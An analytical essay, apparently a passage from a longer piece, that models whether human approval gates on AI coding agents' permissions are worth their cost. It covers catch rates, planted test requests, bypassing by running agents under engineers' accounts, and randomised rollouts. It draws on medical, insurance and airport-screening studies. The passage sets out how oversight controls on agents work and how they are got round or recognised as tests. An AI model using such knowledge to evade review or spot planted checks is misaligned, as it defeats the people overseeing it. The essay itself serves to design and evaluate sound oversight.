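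Discipline has similar limits. If Okta's 52 per cent applied to a company with 1,000 employees, 520 would have broken the rule at least once. The company could not punish them all, and punishing a few would seem arbitrary, especially if their managers had encouraged them.

Blocking works better at the resource the company wants to protect than at the tool. The company doesn't need to recognise every agent if the production database rejects dangerous changes from any account without a current grant. This would require removing engineers' standing write access, so that an agent running under an engineer's account doesn't inherit it. Engineers would then need temporary write access for repairs they now make by hand. If that takes a day to arrange, they have a new reason to look for a workaround.

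## Testing whether a gate is worth its cost

A gate makes a change more dangerous if it leads an engineer to run the agent under her own account, because the agent can then access more than she would have requested. The gate is worth keeping only if the harm reviewers prevent exceeds the cost of their time plus the extra harm from workarounds. A company can estimate both sides of this comparison with six numbers.

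### The calculation

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of requests that are dangerous | 0.2% |
| H | Harm done by one dangerous request | $50,000 |
| c | Catch rate | 13.6% |
| r | Cost of reviewing one request | $0.50, or 20 seconds at $90 an hour |
| b | Share of requests that go round the gate | To be found |
| m | How many times more harmful those requests become | 1.5 |

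With no gate, the average request does pH of harm, or $100. With a gate, a share 1 − b of requests goes through review, which prevents cpH of harm per request and costs r. The remaining share b avoids review and does m times the original harm, which adds (m − 1)pH per request. The average gain per request, compared with having no gate, is therefore

(1 − b)(cpH − r) − b(m − 1)pH.

Setting this to zero and solving for b gives the share of bypassing at which the gate stops being worth its cost:

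b* = (cpH − r) / (cpH − r + (m − 1)pH).

In the example, reviewing a request prevents $13.60 of harm and costs 50 cents, a net gain of $13.10. A request that bypasses the gate adds $50 of harm. The gate therefore breaks even when about 21 per cent of requests bypass it (13.10 / 63.10).

| Catch rate | Time per review | Gain per reviewed request | Loss per bypassed request | Break-even bypassing |
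|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | $4.50 | $50 | 8% |
| 13.6% | 20 seconds | $13.10 | $50 | 21% |
| 75.8% | 33 seconds | $74.98 | $50 | 60% |

The first two catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, the first late in a session and the second overall. The third catch rate and the 33-second review time come from a different experiment, by Hossain and colleagues, in which half of the requests were unsafe. Both figures are for people who saw the fullest request. The other inputs, including the 20 seconds, are invented, so the table shows how the answer changes with the catch rate, not whether any real gate is worthwhile.

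If reviews cost little compared with the harm they prevent, r hardly matters and the break-even share is close to c / (c + m − 1). p and H, which are hard to estimate, cancel out, but the result depends heavily on m. With a 13.6 per cent catch rate, the gate breaks even at 57 per cent bypassing if m is 1.1, but at only 6 per cent if m is 3. Removing engineers' standing write access lowers m.

The values of p and H do matter when deciding whether to review a request at all, because cpH has to exceed r even if nobody bypasses the gate. With the example's other figures, a 20-second review loses money if a dangerous request would do less than about $1,800 of harm, as a wrong total on an unsent invoice might. The review cost includes more than reading time. If each request interrupts an engineer for ten minutes, r rises from $0.50 to $15.50, and the gate with a 13.6 per cent catch rate loses money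 on average.

A stricter gate may catch more but also lead more people to bypass it. Suppose the gate with the 13.6 per cent catch rate has a bypass rate of 5 per cent. Replacing it with the gate that has a 75.8 per cent catch rate would still be an improvement unless the bypass rate rose above about 52 per cent.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

Reviewers also refuse some harmless requests. If they refuse a share f of these and each wrong refusal costs W, the company should subtract (1 − p)fW from the gain on each reviewed request. In the experiment, people who saw the fullest request refused 14.2 per cent of legitimate requests. If an engineer then spends half an hour arguing her case again, W is $45 and the break-even share falls only from 60 to 58 per cent. But if W is about $530, or nearly six hours of her time, the company gains nothing from the gate even if nobody bypasses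 it.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors complied with 57.2 per cent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent under standard practice. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. None of them came to harm, but very few wrong refusals can do serious damage when a gate blocks urgent treatment.

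### Measuring each input

| Input | What the company can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share, p | A random sample of requests that an expert judges without time pressure | At 0.2%, a sample of 500 contains one on average |
| Harm, H | Past incidents and the time taken to restore data in rehearsals | The worst harm may not have happened yet |
| Catch rate, c | Harmless planted requests | Approvers may recognise them |
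| Review cost, r | Time to write, read and answer a request, plus work lost while waiting | Short reading times may mean skill or inattention |
| Wrong refusals, f | Refused requests that a second reviewer judges harmless | Some engineers give up without appealing |
| Bypassing, b | Agents' changes with no matching grant | Agents may act under staff accounts |
| Extra harm, m | What bypassing agents could reach, compared with a normal grant | Somebody has to find them first |

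Airports have long measured catch rates with planted tests. Software projects pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one airport caught 88 per cent of the fake threats. But 51 officers who rated a sample of the images found a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34 per cent of them, so the catch rate may partly measure how well officers recognise fakes.

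A planted request for the coding agent would be equally easy to spot if it named an engineer nobody knew. The company could instead copy a real request and change one important detail, such as removing the filter that limits a deletion to one invoice. The system that issues permissions must recognise the planted request and grant nothing, whatever the approver answers.

Planting requests also changes how people review. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the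 extra trials contained it.

If approvers behave the same way, planting only database deletions may make them better at catching deletions but not at noticing data leaks. A company should plant several kinds of dangerous requests, and it should keep planting them because the measured catch rate may fall once approvers stop expecting tests.

A small number of planted requests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If approvers catch 12 of 30, the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 58 per cent. But a manager who handles four requests a week sees about 100 in six months, so adding 30 planted ones would make up nearly a quarter of her reviews. The company could give her fewer and combine her results with those of other approvers who handle similar requests.

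Review times should be measured with people who have learned the process. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that making clinicians re-enter a patient's identity added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session on average, but only 4.0 seconds for those more familiar with the system.

Hospitals also use later reversals to find mistakes that got through. Their software flags cases where a clinician orders something for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and orders it for another patient within the next ten. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these sequences and confirmed that 170, or 76 per cent, were errors. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, recommend phoning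 the clinician soon afterwards to find out what happened. They prefer this method to self-reporting by staff, which biases the count.

The company could also search its database log for the agent's changes that a person reversed and replaced within a day, then ask that person why. This search would miss errors that nobody noticed and harm that nobody could reverse.

The share of permissions that an agent never uses shows whether requests are broader than necessary. It should fall if the gate makes engineers think about what they request, and may rise if a longer form leads them to ask for more at once. Unused access also increases H.

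To estimate bypassing, the company can search for unapproved agents in two ways and compare the results. Suppose it finds 30 in the production log and 20 by searching employees' expenses and network traffic, with ten appearing in both. The second search found a third of the agents the first had found. If it found the same share of all unapproved agents, there are about 60, of which the company has found 40. The true number is higher if the two searches tend to miss the same agents. The company then needs to count these agents' changes, because b is a share of requests, not of agents.

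### Why approvals and incidents mislead on their own

An approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97 per cent, is weak evidence of what share of dangerous requests a reviewer catches. If 0.2 per cent of requests are dangerous, catching all of them instead of none lowers the reviewer's approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Incident counts are closer to what the company cares about, but serious incidents are rare. A company with 40 requests a week would expect about four dangerous ones a year. If a new gate stopped half of them, the company would still have about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least as many incidents in the gate's first year as in the year before.

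Incident counts also depend on which requests go through which gate. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used past code changes at Meta to test how well a model could predict serious incidents. The half of changes that the model ranked riskiest contained 84.6 per cent of those that caused incidents. The other half's incident rate was therefore less than a fifth as high, before any difference in review.

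The same cause could explain much of the low incident rate among changes that Meta's software later approved. Adams and colleagues report a better check in a footnote. Experts examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Any company can make the same check after an incident, though people who know what went wrong may struggle to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

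The figures from Abreu and colleagues also help in deciding where to put a gate. The table applies them to the earlier example, with an average p of 0.2 per cent and a catch rate of 13.6 per cent.

| Changes, ranked by predicted risk | Share of incident-causing changes | Most a review is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | $51 |
| Next 5% | 9.2% | $25 |
| Next 40% | 56.7% | $19 |
| Safest 50% | 15.4% | $4 |

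A review that costs $15.50, including the interruption, is worthwhile for the first three groups but not for the safest half. A better model would place more of the incident-causing changes among those it ranks riskiest. The best one Abreu and colleagues tested placed about 42 per cent of them in the riskiest tenth, compared with 27.9 per cent for the model above. These results are for code changes, and permission requests may be harder to rank because a company has fewer past examples.

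### What other industries have tested

No company appears to have published a randomised trial of a gate on AI agents' permissions across its working teams, and the closest equivalents come from medicine.

Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three ways of ordering drugs and tests. One group had to confirm the patient's identity in an alert, another had to re-enter it, and the third ordered as usual. The alert reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order, as measured by quick reversals, by 16 per cent, and re-entry reduced them by 40 per cent. Re-entry took more effort but prevented more errors, probably because clinicians had to look up the information that would reveal the mistake.

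The re-entry step took 6.6 seconds per ordering session. If 90 in every 100,000 sessions contained such an error, the step would prevent about 36 errors per 100,000 sessions and take 183 hours of clinicians' time, or about five hours per error prevented. Clinicians themselves had noticed and cancelled every order counted in this measure, so the main benefit would come from preventing errors they would not have noticed. The calculation assumes that the step reduces those errors by the same proportion.

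Another sensible precaution showed no benefit in a trial. US guidance had recommended limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, because someone switching between records might order for the wrong patient. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four. The rates of wrong-patient orders were almost identical, at 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. The trial might have missed a modest benefit, because clinicians allowed four records completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open.

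The guidance later dropped the recommendation. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, other studies had also found no benefit, and clinicians had reported using colleagues' log-ins to get around the limit. The equivalent workaround for agents is running one under somebody else's account. The trial measured errors but not how often clinicians borrowed log-ins, so it provides no figure for b.

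Researchers have compared the costs and benefits of health insurers' approval rules more fully. Many American insurers pay for certain expensive drugs only after a doctor explains in writing why the patient needs them. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income members of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare had assigned many of them to drug plans at random, so the researchers could compare people whose plans required approval for a drug with similar people whose plans did not.

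The approval requirement reduced use of the restricted drugs by 26.9 per cent. Brot and colleagues estimate that it saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost $10 in paperwork. In a simulation that extended the requirement to every drug, the added paperwork costs exceeded the added savings. Insurers had apparently required approval for the drugs where it was most worthwhile, which supports sorting requests before reviewing them.

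It is less clear whether patients gained overall. About half of those deterred from using a restricted drug took no related drug instead. Brot and colleagues estimated that the treatment patients gave up was worth $56 a year per person if the process deterred those who valued the drug least, and $207 if it deterred people at random. Subtracting these amounts from the $86 net saving leaves a gain of about $30 in the first case and a loss of about $121 in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the requirement improved or damaged patients' health.

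They also compare their results with research on other bureaucratic hurdles, and suggest that a hurdle is more likely to work well if it draws out useful information than if it relies on inconvenience alone. This suggests that, before an agent is given a permission, asking when someone last restored the backup is likely to work better than making every engineer wait three days.

### Introducing a gate in random order

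A company that plans to introduce a gate gradually can test it by randomizing the order in which teams get it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that every group starts without the change and has it by the end, and that the random order makes it less likely that other differences between the groups explain the result.

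For eight teams, the schedule might look like this.

| Month | Teams with the gate | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |

Before the first month, the company should write down which results would justify keeping the gate. Each month, it should record quick reversals, unused permissions, changes made by unapproved agents, and the time engineers spend on requests. It should also plant test requests for the teams that have the gate.

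*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns that researchers must account for changes over time. If a new model arrived in month 3 and halved the agents' errors, a before-and-after comparison would make the gate look responsible for the improvement. Comparing teams with and without the gate in the same month avoids this. According to the article, it is also unjustified to delay a change just to measure a benefit that nobody doubts. A company with no protection against an agent deleting its backups should therefore add some everywhere at once.

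Suppose each team's agents make 500 changes a month, and people quickly reverse 2 per cent of them. Over the five months, the company would expect about 200 reversals in the 20 team-months without the gate. If the gate reduced reversals by 30 per cent, there would be about 140 in the 20 team-months with it. That difference is probably too large to be chance, unless the teams vary a great deal. Serious incidents might be a tenth as common, so the same reduction would mean 14 instead of 20, which could easily be chance.

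Engineers on a gated team can also spoil the comparison by asking colleagues on an ungated team to run an agent for them. The company should count this as bypassing the gate and attribute the change to the team that wanted it.

Nine intensive care units in the Netherlands ran a trial of this kind in 2018 and 2019. In random order, they adopted software that warned doctors only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Dangerous combinations fell by about a quarter, from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses, but the estimated reduction was only 12 per cent after researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients. Five of the units had already used broader warnings and four had not, so the result combines the effects of removing unnecessary warnings and introducing useful ones. A company that wants to know whether fewer prompts work better should analyse teams that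 already have broad prompts separately from teams that don't.

### A date on which the gate ends

A company usually adds a gate after something goes wrong, and nobody wants to be blamed for removing it. If every gate has an end date, the people who want to keep one have to show what it has achieved. Amazon gave its two-reviewer rule 90 days, but published accounts include no criterion for deciding whether to renew it. The closest published example of a gate ending because of evidence is the limit on open patient records, which had no automatic end date. The guidance recommended the limit in 2016, and the limit stayed in place until somebody revised the guidance.

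Suppose a gate on production access comes up for renewal after six months. Approvers caught 12 of 30 planted requests, each review cost $15.50, and the two searches suggest that 20 per cent of requests bypassed the gate. If we use the earlier values for harm and ignore wrong refusals, the gate would break even with 33 per cent of requests bypassing it, so it appears worthwhile. But if the true catch rate is 25 per cent, the lowest plausible value, the gate would break even at 16 per cent and the company is losing money. The manager could renew it for three months while the engineers simplify the request form and plant more test requests.

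If the gate still fails the test, the company should first consider replacing it with a less burdensome control, such as a database limit on how many rows the agent can change. It also has to decide what happens if the gate's end date passes before anyone has looked at the results. For small, reversible changes, the gate can expire and the agent can carry on without it. For access to the production database, the agent's permission should expire on the same day as the gate, so that a forgotten renewal doesn't leave the agent free to act without review.
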